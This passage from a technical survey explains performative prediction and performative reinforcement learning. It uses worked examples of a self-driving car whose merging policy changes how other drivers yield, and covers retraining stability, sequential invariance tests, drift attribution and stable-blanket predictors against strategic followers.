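The operator must also choose how often to deploy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare *greedy* deployment, which releases the model after every update, with *lazy* deployment, which gathers more data under each model before releasing the next. Lazy deployment uses fewer releases but more data. Greedy deployment works best when people respond weakly, and lazy deployment converges faster when they respond strongly.

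### Drivers who adapt gradually

So far, drivers have adapted fully before each refit. Suppose instead that the more responsive drivers, who made retraining oscillate, complete only half of their adjustment before each refit. If they are used to p = 0.2, retraining first gives 0.56, as before, but the yield rate then falls from 78% to 67.2% instead of 56.4%. The next policies are 0.344 and 0.366, and p soon settles at 0.364, because slower adaptation by the drivers has the same effect as smaller steps.

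If drivers adapt very slowly, though, an unstable policy can look stable. Suppose the operator refits every day and drivers close 1% of the gap each day. After the first move to 0.56, the next refit gives 0.556. An engineer who stops retraining once the daily change falls below 0.01 would stop there, far from the stable point at 0.364. Drivers would keep adapting for months, and the yield rate would fall from 78% toward 57%.

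Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Brown and colleagues (2022) proved convergence for data that change over time, under a generalized sensitivity condition. The relevant distribution for their operator is the one that eventually results from keeping a model deployed. In the example, that is the yield rate after the drivers have adapted.

### Sequential decisions

A merge ends in one step, but most driving decisions influence which situations come next. For such decisions, Mandal and colleagues define stability and optimality using their policy-dependent kernel and reward. Let V(π, π′) be the total discounted reward of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A policy π is stable if no other policy gets a higher total discounted reward in the environment that π produces, and optimal if it maximizes V(π, π).

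Retraining now means solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the latest kernel and reward. Mandal and colleagues solve it in terms of the occupancy measure d(s, a), here a discounted count of visits instead of a share of time. For a fixed environment, the total reward is a simple sum, Σ d(s, a) r(s, a). The counts must also balance,

Σₐ d(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s | s′, a),

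so that visits to a state equal starts in that state plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Here γ is the discount factor again. To recover the policy, one divides d(s, a) by the total for state s.

The change of variables helps because the average of two optimal occupancy measures is also optimal, while the average of two optimal policies may not be. Given this property, a fixed-point theorem shows that a stable occupancy measure exists if small changes in d cause only small changes in P and r. Mandal and colleagues assume that these changes are at most ε_p and ε_r times the change in d.

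Retraining may not reach a stable point even when one exists. The total reward is linear in d, like the loss that made retraining jump between −1 and 1, so if one route is even slightly faster, the best policy always takes it. Drivers then crowd that route, and the next policy always takes the other.

Mandal and colleagues fix this by regularization. They subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the reward, which favors spreading visits over states and actions and gives the objective the curvature it lacks. They prove that retraining converges if

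λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. The proof is harder than for prediction because the kernel appears in the balance equations, so the set of allowed d changes in every round. Mandal and colleagues work with the dual problem, which replaces the constraints with prices for breaking them.

The guarantee requires a very large λ. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, the threshold is about 40,000. Mandal and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so the counts d sum to 10 and the penalty is at least 500,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total reward can't exceed 10. The system would therefore spread its visits almost as evenly as the kernel allows and practically ignore its task.

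Experiments suggest that much less regularization can be enough. In a grid world, a first agent chose where to move an actor, and a group of other agents could overrule it by accepting a penalty. These agents responded to the first agent's policy by favoring actions with higher value, and a parameter β controlled how sharply they favored them. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the response was very sharp (β = 200), but settled when it was smoother. With β fixed at 10, retraining converged only for large enough λ, and faster as λ rose. These results come from one small simulated environment, so they are weak evidence about what λ a fleet of cars would need.

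More regularization also changes the policy that retraining converges to. Suppose the operator adds p²/4 to the original penalty of p²/2. With the more responsive drivers, retraining then gives p′ = (0.8 − 1.2p)/1.5 and settles at about 0.30. Under the original penalty, the best policy for the data at that point is 0.44, so the policy is stable only for the objective that the operator adopted to make retraining settle. Mandal and colleagues bound how far such a policy can be from stability under the original objective, and the bound shrinks to zero as the response weakens.

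Learning from samples also assumes that data from the policy in use cover the states and actions that the best policy for the new environment would visit. Data from a car that has stopped pushing violate this condition because they contain no pushes.

### Many states

The number of states appears in the threshold for λ, and a real car has far too many states to list. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state and action with a short list of known features, such as speeds and distances. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, with coefficients that may change with the policy.

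Besides limited sensitivity, they assume that the environment responds only to the policy itself, that no feature is redundant, and that any two different occupancy measures differ noticeably in their average features. Without the last condition, many patterns of behavior would look alike, and retraining could settle on one that isn't stable.

In the simpler setting, enough regularization could always guarantee convergence. For linear decision processes, the theorem also requires the sensitivity of the transitions to be below a fixed limit, so if other drivers respond too strongly, raising λ doesn't restore the guarantee.

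The number of samples per round depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. It grows with the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. When Mandal and Radanović apply their result to a short list of states, the required λ is smaller than in the earlier theorem by a factor of S^{3/2}/(1 − γ)³. With two states and γ = 0.9, that factor is about 2,800, ignoring constants, so much of the 40,000 above probably came from the method of proof.

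One of their applications is a leader-follower game in which the follower, as in the grid world, favors higher-value actions with sharpness β. Their bound on the sensitivity grows with β, because a sharper follower can switch actions after a smaller change in the leader's policy.

### Looking for the optimal policy instead

All these methods refit to the latest environment, so at best they find a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the optimal policy, which in general is different. Finding it requires knowing how the environment changes with the policy, which data from a single policy don't show.

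To measure this change directly, the method deploys pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions, and evaluates each in the environment it produces. The difference in value gives the slope in that direction. After averaging over many random directions, the method steps toward the policy that looks best according to the estimated slope. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which never leaves the set of valid policies.

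For the merging car, one pair of trials around the stable point, p = 0.5, is enough to show that pushing less is better. If the operator tries p = 0.45 and p = 0.55 and waits for drivers to adapt to each, the car earns 0.137 per merge at p = 0.45 and 0.107 at p = 0.55. From the records at p = 0.5 alone, no small change appears to help.

The paper proves that this method reaches the optimal policy for the regularized objective, to any chosen precision, under three assumptions. The kernel and reward must have limited sensitivity to the policy, their rates of change must vary smoothly with the policy, and the system must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency under any policy. The regularization, which here rewards randomness in the choice of actions, must also be strong relative to how much the kernel and reward respond to the policy. In a simulated environment, the method scored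 higher than retraining did on both the regularized and the original objective.

The number of evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the allowed shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many evaluations. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but on the road every evaluation is a deployment, and drivers need time to adapt to each one. Some of the trial policies may also be unsafe.

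The same paper describes work by Rank and colleagues (2024) on environments that adjust gradually to a policy. Their method delays retraining and uses data from several rounds. It converges faster, but to a stable policy rather than an optimal one.

### Mixtures of models and strong feedback

When D is discontinuous, a stable model may not exist. Results from 2026 show that a stable mixture of models doesn't require D to be continuous and can be found in few deployments. To use a mixture, an operator draws one of its models at random for each period.

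The first counterexample in the table of failures shows why randomizing can help. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the operator uses θ = 0.5 half the time and θ = 0.49 the other half. The pooled data then contain equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the best single model is θ = 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.2501 for θ = 0.49. The operator would have almost no reason to change either model when retraining, although neither is stable alone.

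This stability depends on pooling. If the operator separates the records by model, the outcome is always 0 under one and always 1 under the other, and both predictions are badly wrong. A stable mixture gives the operator no reason to retrain on the pooled data, but it can hide a very strong response to the deployed model.

Retraining can find something useful even when feedback is strong. Hardt proved in 2026 that regularized retraining still converges to the direction of a model-independent signal. This signal is the part of the outcome that people's features would predict whatever model was in use.

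A simple linear case shows how this can happen. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the signal has coefficients s, and deploying a model θ adds κθ to them. With a regularization strength of λ, retraining gives

θ′ = (s + κθ) / (1 + λ).

If κ is 1.5 and there is no regularization, the coefficients grow without limit. With λ = 1, they settle at 2s, which is in the right direction but twice the right size. The model ranks people correctly by the signal, but the outcomes it produces have coefficients s + 1.5 × 2s = 4s, so three quarters of the pattern in the data comes from the feedback.

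The direction is right in this case because feedback is equally strong for every feature. If κ were 1.5 for one feature and 0.5 for another, the first coefficient would settle at twice its true value and the second at two thirds of its true value. Retraining would still converge, but the ratio of the first coefficient to the second would be three times the true ratio.

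## Why tests for unchanged mechanisms break down

An operator who keeps refitting a world model needs a way to detect when the model no longer describes the environment. The usual tool is an invariance test, but such a test can have exactly its stated error rate and still provide almost no information about the next policy.

### What an invariance test compares

Suppose each record has an environment index E, such as the month or city in which the car collected it. Kühne and colleagues call a set of features invariant for an outcome if the outcome is independent of E given those features. In other words, once you know the features, knowing the environment doesn't help you predict the outcome. For a transition kernel, the features are the current state and action and the outcome is the next state, so the hypothesis is that P(s′ | s, a) is the same in every environment.

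For the merging car, the simplest test compares the yield rates in January and June. If drivers yielded to 75% of pushes in one month and 74% in the other, chance could easily explain the gap. The test rejects the hypothesis that the mechanism is unchanged when the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Engineers don't always know where one environment ends and the next begins. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) handles a single long sequence in which conditions may change over time, as long as the relation of interest stays the same. It assumes a linear relation with Gaussian noise, because a test that allowed relations of any shape would have little power in a finite sample.

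### Checking after every merge

The engineers would like to check after every merge rather than wait until June, but repeated checking invalidates an ordinary test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

A sequential test avoids this by building up the evidence as a product. Let P̂ be the world model's kernel and q a rival kernel that the engineers choose before seeing the outcome. The product starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by the ratio

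q(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a).

The engineers reject P̂ once the product reaches 1 divided by the significance level, which is 20 for a 5% test. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a version for Markov chains that averages the product over many rival kernels, so the engineers don't have to guess the right one.

To see why this works, suppose P̂ is correct. Given the state s and action a, the average value of the ratio is

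Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × q(s′ | s, a) / P̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ q(s′ | s, a) = 1,

where both sums run over the possible next states. The product therefore also has an average of 1, however long the test runs. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes such a product as the wealth of someone betting against the hypothesis. If P̂ is correct, the bets are fair. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The engineers can therefore look as often as they like and stop whenever they like.

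The car's policy doesn't appear in this calculation, so the ratio still averages 1 for every state and action even if the car pushes more often after a run of polite drivers or avoids a junction where it had conflicts. This makes the test seem ideal for a system whose actions determine what data it collects. But the recorded state must include whatever the car used to choose its action. If the car pushes only when it sees the driver behind slow down, and the records omit the slowing, pushes will succeed more often than P̂ implies even though nothing has changed.

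In the merge example, suppose P̂ gives a yield rate of 75% and the rival gives 60%. Each yield multiplies the product by 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. If P̂ is correct, the average factor is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1. If drivers have adapted to p = 1 and yield only 60% of the time, the product typically reaches 20 after about 55 pushes.

### What a rejection leaves open

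Suppose the engineers fitted their model at p = 0.2, where drivers yielded to 84% of pushes, and the car now runs at p = 0.68 with a yield rate of 69.6%. The test rejects the model. Drivers may have responded to the pushier car, but roadworks may also have made everyone impatient, or the model may have been wrong from the start because the engineers fitted it to a few unusually polite drivers.

The operator needs to know which explanation is right, because each predicts a different result if the car goes back to p = 0.2. If drivers responded to the policy, the yield rate should return to 84%. If roadworks are the cause, the rate will stay near 70% until they end. If the model was wrong, the rate was never 84%.

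A model can fail even when no other agents respond to the policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports an experiment in ScienceWorld, a simulated text environment. One run kept its world model fixed while the policy improved, and the share of observations that the model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. In runs that kept updating the model, the share stayed between 84% and 86%. Each model was tested on the states that its own policy visited. The most likely explanation is that the improving policy reached states that the fixed model had never described well. An invariance test on the fixed model's predictions could therefore reject invariance because the visited states had changed, even though nothing in the simulator had.

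Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, distinguish *performative drift*, caused by a deployed model's predictions, from *intrinsic drift*, which has any other cause. They note that ordinary drift detectors react to both, so an alarm alone can't be used to tell which has occurred.

Finding out which part of the environment changed doesn't show whether the deployed policy caused the change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) separates changes in the root variables of a causal graph, which it calls exogenous, from changes in how one variable affects another, which it calls endogenous. In work on performative prediction, however, "endogenous" means that the deployed model caused the change. Cameras could show that the drivers had changed and the road had not, but drivers who yield less because of a new traffic law would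 look the same in the recordings as drivers who yield less because of the car.

### Data from a single policy

A pass can be as uninformative as a failure. Kühne and colleagues define invariance over every environment that can occur after deployment, including those that people create by responding to the policy. The engineers can test only the environments in their training data, and their records from January and June, both at p = 0.5, cover only one policy. Lucas raised the same objection to economic forecasts that used data from past policies to predict the effects of new ones.

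*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that when predictions influence the people they concern, and the deployed model always makes the same prediction for the same features, the data can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features, even if they include every prediction. For example, suppose a person's outcome is 0.5x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ the prediction, and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x. Every outcome then equals x, just as it would if the outcome were x regardless of the prediction. A new model that predicts 0.2 less for everyone would lower outcomes by 0.1 in the first case and leave them unchanged in the second.

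They also calculate the extra squared error when a model trained under one set of predictions is used under another. If a prediction changes the outcome by k times its own size, the extra error is k² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. The merge example follows the same pattern. A yield rate learned at p = 0.5 and used at p′ has an extra squared error of 0.09(p′ − 0.5)², which is zero at p′ = 0.5, where the engineers test it.

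Randomized predictions can solve the problem, but only if the deployed model affects each person's outcome solely through that person's own prediction. The car already randomizes between pushing and waiting, but this doesn't help, because drivers respond to how often it pushes overall.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies when an agent can trust its world model, deliberately builds the same ambiguity into 400 pairs of simulated worlds. The worlds in each pair share a learned model and a passive record but differ in what one untried action does, so no analysis of the record alone can tell them apart.

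### Drivers who take time to respond

Suppose the operator does change the policy, from p = 0.5 to p = 1, and tests the old model every week. Drivers close 1% of the gap to their new yield rate each day, and the car makes 100 pushes a day. In the first week, the yield rate averages 0.6 percentage points below the model's 75%. Chance variation in the rate over the week's 700 pushes is about 1.6 points, so the model will almost certainly pass. In the third month, drivers yield to about 67% of pushes and the test will almost certainly reject the model, but conflicts will have exceeded the 30% limit since about day 41.

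The sequential test can do even worse if it starts on the day of the change. While drivers still behave as before, most pushes succeed and the product shrinks. With a rival yield rate of 60%, this continues on average until the true rate falls below 67.8%, around day 65, when the product is close to 10⁻⁶⁴. It then has to grow back to 20, which takes until about day 150. A new test started after two months would usually reject within three weeks. The engineers could start one every month, but they would have to divide the 5% error rate among the tests. Zhou and colleagues include versions that test for a changepoint, which address the same problem.

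How long to wait depends on the responders. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that traffic may settle within hours of new route recommendations, while loan applicants may take years to learn how to respond to a scoring model. To describe gradual adaptation, the distribution map must take both the deployed model and the previous distribution as inputs. Passing the test is evidence about the long run only once the distribution has stopped moving under the deployed model.

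Even a stable yield rate can mislead, because some drivers may not have adapted yet. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study groups that acquire the information and resources to respond at different rates. Suppose a fifth of the car's encounters are with taxi drivers, who adapt to p = 1 within a week, while everyone else takes a year. The yield rate drops from 75% to 72% and then levels off. A model refitted then would predict a conflict rate of 28%, safely under the limit, and would pass its tests for months. Once the other drivers adapt, the conflict rate will be 40%.

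*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) simulates changes in rewards and transitions and estimates when they happened. For abrupt changes, its estimates cluster at the true date. An operator could compare the estimated date with the release date of a new policy, and a close match would be some evidence that drivers responded to the policy. But if drivers respond slowly, the largest change may come long after the release, when many other things could have caused it.

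### Pooled records

Combining records from several policies does not necessarily avoid these problems. If a model pools equal numbers of pushes at p = 0.2 and p = 0.68, where the yield rates are 84% and 69.6%, it predicts 76.8% for both. It therefore overstates conflicts by 7.2 percentage points at the first policy and understates them by the same amount at the second. Its prediction is correct at p = 0.44, but no one has deployed that policy.

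The pooled model will pass a test if the engineers shuffle the records and drop the policy labels. Each outcome then looks like an independent toss of a coin that comes up "yield" 76.8% of the time. More data would confirm this rate more precisely.

The pooled yield rate depends on how long each policy ran. If the engineers pool equal numbers of merges instead, most of the pushes come from the policy with p = 0.68, and the yield rate is 72.9%. A later change in the mix of policies would therefore look like a change in drivers, even if drivers always respond to each policy in the same way.

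Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that anyone collecting such data must record the deployed model's predictions. For the car, this means recording p with every merge. Even this may not be enough, because people can respond to earlier policies as well as the current one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes a setting where the data may depend on every model deployed so far. Records labeled p = 0.5 could then differ depending on whether the car had previously been timid or pushy.

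### Refitting after a rejection

In most monitoring problems, refitting a world model is the right response when a test rejects it. Here, however, the refitted model leads to a new policy and so to a new kernel, which can lead to another rejection. On the car's retraining path, the test correctly rejects the model fitted at p = 0.2 when p = 0.68, and then correctly rejects its replacement when p = 0.392.

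Even a false alarm can start this. Suppose the car is at p = 0.5 and, by chance, drivers yield to only 210 of 300 pushes in one week. At the 5% level, a test rejects the correct rate of 75%. The engineers refit the model to 70%, which makes p = 0.4 the best policy, and drivers respond by yielding 78% of the time. A test on the next 300 pushes will probably reject the 70% rate, this time correctly, because the engineers' reaction to the false alarm changed the kernel.

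*Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) measures drift in simulations based on credit data, where people shifted their features in response to a classifier. The classifier either stayed fixed or was retrained on new data each round. After ten rounds, the features had moved an average distance of 1.07 from the originals under the fixed classifier, with almost no variation between runs, and 1.26 under the retrained one, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

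A separate classifier was trained to withstand the drift, using data from before and after the drift's first step. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 57% over the ten rounds when the drift kept its direction, and to 52% when retraining changed the direction. The results also varied much more between runs in the second case.

Retraining still kept the ordinary classifier's accuracy at about 72%, so this is no reason to avoid retraining when correct labels arrive quickly. But it suggests that each refit makes the engineers' knowledge of the previous drift less useful. A formula generated the responses, so the experiment can't show how much real borrowers would vary.

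### How many pushes a test needs

These rejections become rarer as retraining approaches its stable point, and an operator might take this as a sign that drivers have stopped responding. A power calculation shows why that would be a mistake. To distinguish yield rates y₁ and y₂ at 5% significance with 80% power, the number of pushes needed under each policy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂)] / (y₁ − y₂)².

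The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the data needed.

| Change in the share of merges with a push, p | Yield rates | Pushes needed under each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.68 | 84.0% and 69.6% | 131 |
| 0.68 to 0.392 | 69.6% and 78.2% | about 400 |
| 0.392 to 0.565 | 78.2% and 73.1% | about 1,070 |
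| 0.565 to 0.461 | 73.1% and 76.2% | about 3,070 |
| 0.461 to 0.523 | 76.2% and 74.3% | about 8,400 |

Each retraining changes the policy less than the one before, so each test needs nearly three times as many pushes as the last. If the car makes 1,000 pushes under each policy, the engineers will probably detect the first three changes and miss the rest. Drivers are equally responsive in every row, with a slope of 0.3, but the smaller policy changes make their response harder to detect.

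An operator at the stable point who tries p = 0.45 has the same difficulty, because distinguishing yield rates of 75% and 76.5% takes about 12,800 pushes under each policy.

The sequential test also needs more data to detect smaller differences. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that the logarithm of the product grows per observation at a rate equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the hypothesis. If the model predicts 75%, the divergence is about 0.054 per push when the true rate is 60%, but only 0.0006 when it is 76.5%. In the second case, the product takes about 4,900 pushes to reach 20, even if the engineers choose the correct rival kernel. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that fixing the length of the test in advance sometimes allows rejection at a threshold below 20, but this doesn't compensate for a difference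 as small as 1.5 points.

A large fleet might collect 12,800 pushes in a day, but a test that can detect a difference of 1.5 points will also detect many changes unrelated to the policy. In the earlier wet-road example, the weather alone lowered the rate of clean merges by 3 points. More data reduces random error, but a rejection still doesn't show whether the policy caused the change.

### Response and outside change together

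In practice, drivers may respond to the car while weather, laws and traffic also change. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model both at once. When the operator deploys a model θ in round t, the data come from the mixture

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

Here D(θ) is the usual distribution map, Pₜ is a distribution that changes for reasons unrelated to the deployed model, and αₜ is the weight on Pₜ. When αₜ = 0, this is ordinary performative prediction, and when αₜ = 1, the deployed model has no influence on the data.

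Because the stable point now differs from round to round, Lee and Zrnic measure how much extra loss the operator accumulates compared with the moving stable points, rather than whether retraining converges. For retraining, this total is at most a constant times the initial distance from the first stable point plus the total distance that the stable points move. Retraining therefore works well if outside conditions change slowly but may do badly if they keep changing by large amounts.

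The outside part also weakens the feedback. If αₜ is at least α in every round, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − α. With the halved penalty, the car's factor was 1.2 and retraining alternated between p = 1 and p = 0.4. If half the drivers ignored the policy and yielded at a fixed rate, the factor would be 0.6 and retraining would settle.

Lee and Zrnic simulated this using credit records from 30,000 people, with an assumed formula for how people respond. When the outside part changed at random every round, the operator did best if its weight faded quickly, but when the outside part stayed the same, the operator did best if its weight remained high. The results support their theory about retraining, but they set αₜ in advance.

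The theory also takes αₜ as given, but an operator generally can't determine it from their records. Suppose the yield rate was 84% in the spring at p = 0.2 and 69.6% in the summer at p = 0.68. The model fits both rates perfectly with αₜ = 0 and the response rule y(p), but also with αₜ = 1 and an outside change that happened to lower the rate by the same amount. Many intermediate explanations fit too, and they imply different effects of returning to p = 0.2. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) models the two influences with separate coefficients, but the same problem arises there if nobody observes the outside factors.

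The operator doesn't need to know αₜ, because verification requires only the overall slope and the current level. If three quarters of drivers respond with a slope of 0.4 and the rest ignore the policy, the overall yield rate changes with a slope of 0.3, exactly as if everyone responded with a slope of 0.3. Two policies running in the same round would share the same Pₜ, so the difference between their results would come from the response alone. The retraining path never provides this comparison, because it deploys one policy at a time.

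### A faulty test or a faulty reading

A statistician could object that the test worked correctly in all of these cases. It rejected when the records didn't fit the model and, apart from the expected share of false alarms, passed when they did. In the first week after a policy change, the kernel really was almost the same. Nobody should have taken a pass as evidence about another policy, or a rejection as evidence of a particular cause.

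This is correct as a statistical point, and it is a good reason to keep running the test. From a rejection, the operator still learns that the world model doesn't fit the policy in use, whatever the cause, and that may justify slowing down or stopping. Some of the mistakes also have simple remedies, such as recording p or starting new tests regularly.

But more careful reading doesn't tell the engineers the kernel under a policy they haven't deployed, because their records contain no sample from it. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry in audits of AI systems, where finding a failure proves that a system isn't robust but passing a targeted set of tests doesn't prove that it is. They show that passing can certify robustness if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. Their auditor can sample any kind of input. The car's engineers can choose any junction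 and hour, but at p = 0.5 they will never meet drivers used to p = 1, so no choice of test cases meets Zhou and colleagues' condition.

The objection also depends on judging each test separately. Operators use tests to decide what to deploy, and a 5% error rate for each test doesn't limit how often the whole cycle of testing, refitting and deploying produces an unsafe policy. In the false-alarm example, every test worked as designed, but the car still changed its behavior for no good reason.

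The engineers can at least test a relevant hypothesis by indexing environments by policy instead of by month. Comparing p = 0.2 with p = 0.68 then tests whether the kernel depends on the policy, and 131 pushes under each are usually enough to detect that the yield rates differ. To attribute the difference to drivers' responses, they would also have to rule out everything else that changed between the two deployments as the cause. To predict the yield rate at p = 1, they would need either a relation that stays the same when drivers respond or an assumption about the shape of y(p) beyond the policies they have tried.

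## Which relationships stay fixed when others respond

If a relationship stays the same when people respond to a policy, engineers can learn it from old records and still rely on it after the policy changes. But using only such relationships can leave out useful information.

US credit scores have traditionally counted accounts on which a person is only an authorized user, able to spend but not liable for the debt. Some companies charge $1,000 to $2,000 to add an applicant to a stranger's old, well-kept account. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit band, although their repayment behavior doesn't change. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule on accounts shared by spouses, FICO gave the accounts less weight instead.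 Ignoring them would have had little effect on overall accuracy but made scores significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

### What the follower may change

Kühne and colleagues analyze such cases as *prediction-intervention games*, a kind of Stackelberg game. The leader uses past data to choose a function f that predicts an outcome Y from features X₁ to X_d. The follower sees f and responds by choosing an environment e from a set 𝓔, so as to maximize a payoff V_e(f). The leader then incurs the expected loss R_e(f). The leader's best choice is the f that minimizes

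max R_e(f) over all e in 𝓔*(f),

where 𝓔*(f) contains the environments that are best for the follower when the leader uses f.

In performative prediction terms, the follower's choice of e determines the distribution D(f). Retraining methods learn about D by deploying models and collecting the results. Here, a causal graph restricts what D can be, so the leader can compare predictors before deploying any of them.

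The graph has an extra node E with an arrow to each feature that the follower can alter. The follower may replace the mechanism of such a feature with a constant or with any function of the feature's existing causes, certain permitted new inputs and random noise. Every other mechanism stays the same.

There must be no arrow from E to Y. The follower can therefore change the causes of the outcome, but not how the outcome depends on them. For example, an insurance customer can fit better brakes but can't change how much those brakes reduce the risk of an accident.

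The follower can also represent a whole population. If individuals choose their own features after seeing certain facts about themselves, the leader faces the same distribution as if a single follower had chosen a rule for everyone. Kühne and colleagues simulated both versions and got almost identical results.

### Causes, effects and the stable blanket

Their main example has five features. To make it concrete, suppose a life insurer wants to predict an applicant's lung damage, Y, and applicants want a low prediction. The labels are invented, but the arrows come from the original graph.

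| Variable | Example | Direct causes | Can the follower alter it? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Smoking | X₂ | Yes | Causal parent |
| X₂ | Age | None in the graph | No | Causal parent |
| Y | Lung damage | X₁, X₂ | Only through X₁ | Outcome |
| X₃ | Scan result | Y | No | Effect that is safe to use |
| X₄ | Reported symptoms | Y, X₂ | Yes | Forbidden descendant |
| X₅ | Doctor's summary of the reported symptoms | X₄ | Only through X₄ | Forbidden descendant |

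The *causal parents* of Y are the features with an arrow directly into Y, here smoking and age. A predictor that uses only these leaves out the symptom report, so an applicant gains nothing by hiding a cough. The applicant can lower the prediction by giving up smoking, but that also reduces the expected lung damage. Smoking may become rarer among applicants, but the expected damage at a given age and level of smoking stays the same.

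The *forbidden descendants* are the effects of Y that the follower can alter, and everything downstream of those effects. Before the insurer used symptom reports, a report of no symptoms was good evidence of healthy lungs. Once applicants know the insurer uses the reports, people with damaged lungs may also report no symptoms. The doctor's summary is unreliable for the same reason, even though the applicant doesn't alter it directly.

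The scan result is also an effect of lung damage, but applicants can't alter it, so it remains as informative as before. The *stable blanket* consists of the causal parents of Y, the direct effects of Y that aren't forbidden, and any other direct causes of those effects. In the example, it contains smoking, age and the scan. If the type of scanner also influenced the scan result, it would include the scanner type too, because the insurer would need that to interpret the scan.

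Applicants may also respond in ways that add arrows to the graph, for instance by adjusting their reported symptoms to fit their scan results. The insurer doesn't have to foresee these arrows if the new inputs exclude the outcome and the forbidden descendants. Kühne and colleagues consider this condition realistic when people choose their actions before seeing the consequences. It is less realistic if someone can change one answer, see how the system responds and then change another.

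### Two kinds of follower

In every permitted environment, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest expected loss of all predictors that don't use forbidden descendants. This holds for losses, such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the average outcome. The stable-blanket predictor is therefore never less accurate than the parent-based predictor in the same environment. But the follower may choose a different environment for each predictor, so the leader could still do worse with the stable-blanket predictor than with the parent-based one.

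Kühne and colleagues rule this out for two kinds of follower. The first is an adversary who maximizes the leader's loss. The stable blanket does at least as well as the parents in every environment, so its worst-case loss can't be higher than theirs.

The second wants a high or low average prediction and pays a cost for changing features. Because both predictors give the correct average outcome for each value of the features they use, the average prediction equals the average outcome in every environment:

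E_e[f_parents(X)] = E_e[Y] = E_e[f_blanket(X)].

For each environment, the follower's payoff is therefore the same under either predictor, so the follower chooses the same environment under both. In that environment, the stable blanket is at least as accurate as the other predictor.

For other objectives, the result can reverse. In one example, the follower wants the average squared prediction to be small and has two environments to choose from. The expected squared errors are:

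| | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment the follower chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal parents | 0.25 | 0.222 | 1 |
| Stable blanket | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The stable blanket predicts the outcome perfectly in environment 1, but its confident predictions of 1 are large when squared, so the follower avoids that environment. The leader would have done better with the less informative predictor.

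### A bound over every permitted response

A leader who doesn't know what the follower wants can use the inequality

max R_e(f) over e in 𝓔*(f) ≤ max R_e(f) over e in 𝓔.

The right-hand side is the loss in the worst permitted environment. It covers a follower who is malicious, selfish or prone to mistakes, as long as the follower makes only permitted changes.

The stable-blanket predictor minimizes this bound among all predictors, including those that use forbidden descendants, if the follower can make strong enough changes. Specifically, for every permitted environment, there must be another in which the stable blanket has the same distribution but the forbidden descendants provide no further information about Y. In the insurance example, this could happen if applicants answered the symptom questions at random. No predictor could then have a lower loss than the stable-blanket predictor,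 whose loss would be the same as in the original environment.

If applicants can only slightly exaggerate or understate their symptoms, this argument fails, and using the reports may be better despite the manipulation.

Kühne and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that the condition can also fail when the follower's power is unlimited. The outcome Y is a fair coin toss, and the follower controls a switch X₂. A gauge X₁ always shows Y correctly when the switch is 0, but shows the wrong value with probability p when the switch is 1. The follower may set the switch in any way, even after seeing Y.

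The switch is a forbidden descendant because it may depend on Y and the follower controls it. The gauge is also a forbidden descendant because it depends on the switch. This leaves the stable blanket empty, so its predictor always gives a probability of 50% and has an expected squared error of 0.25.

A better predictor trusts the gauge completely when the switch is 0 and with probability 1 − p when it is 1. Suppose p = 0.1. The error is zero at the first setting, and at the second it is

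0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The error is therefore at most 0.09, whatever the follower does. The follower can choose how often the gauge is unreliable but can't alter how it works.

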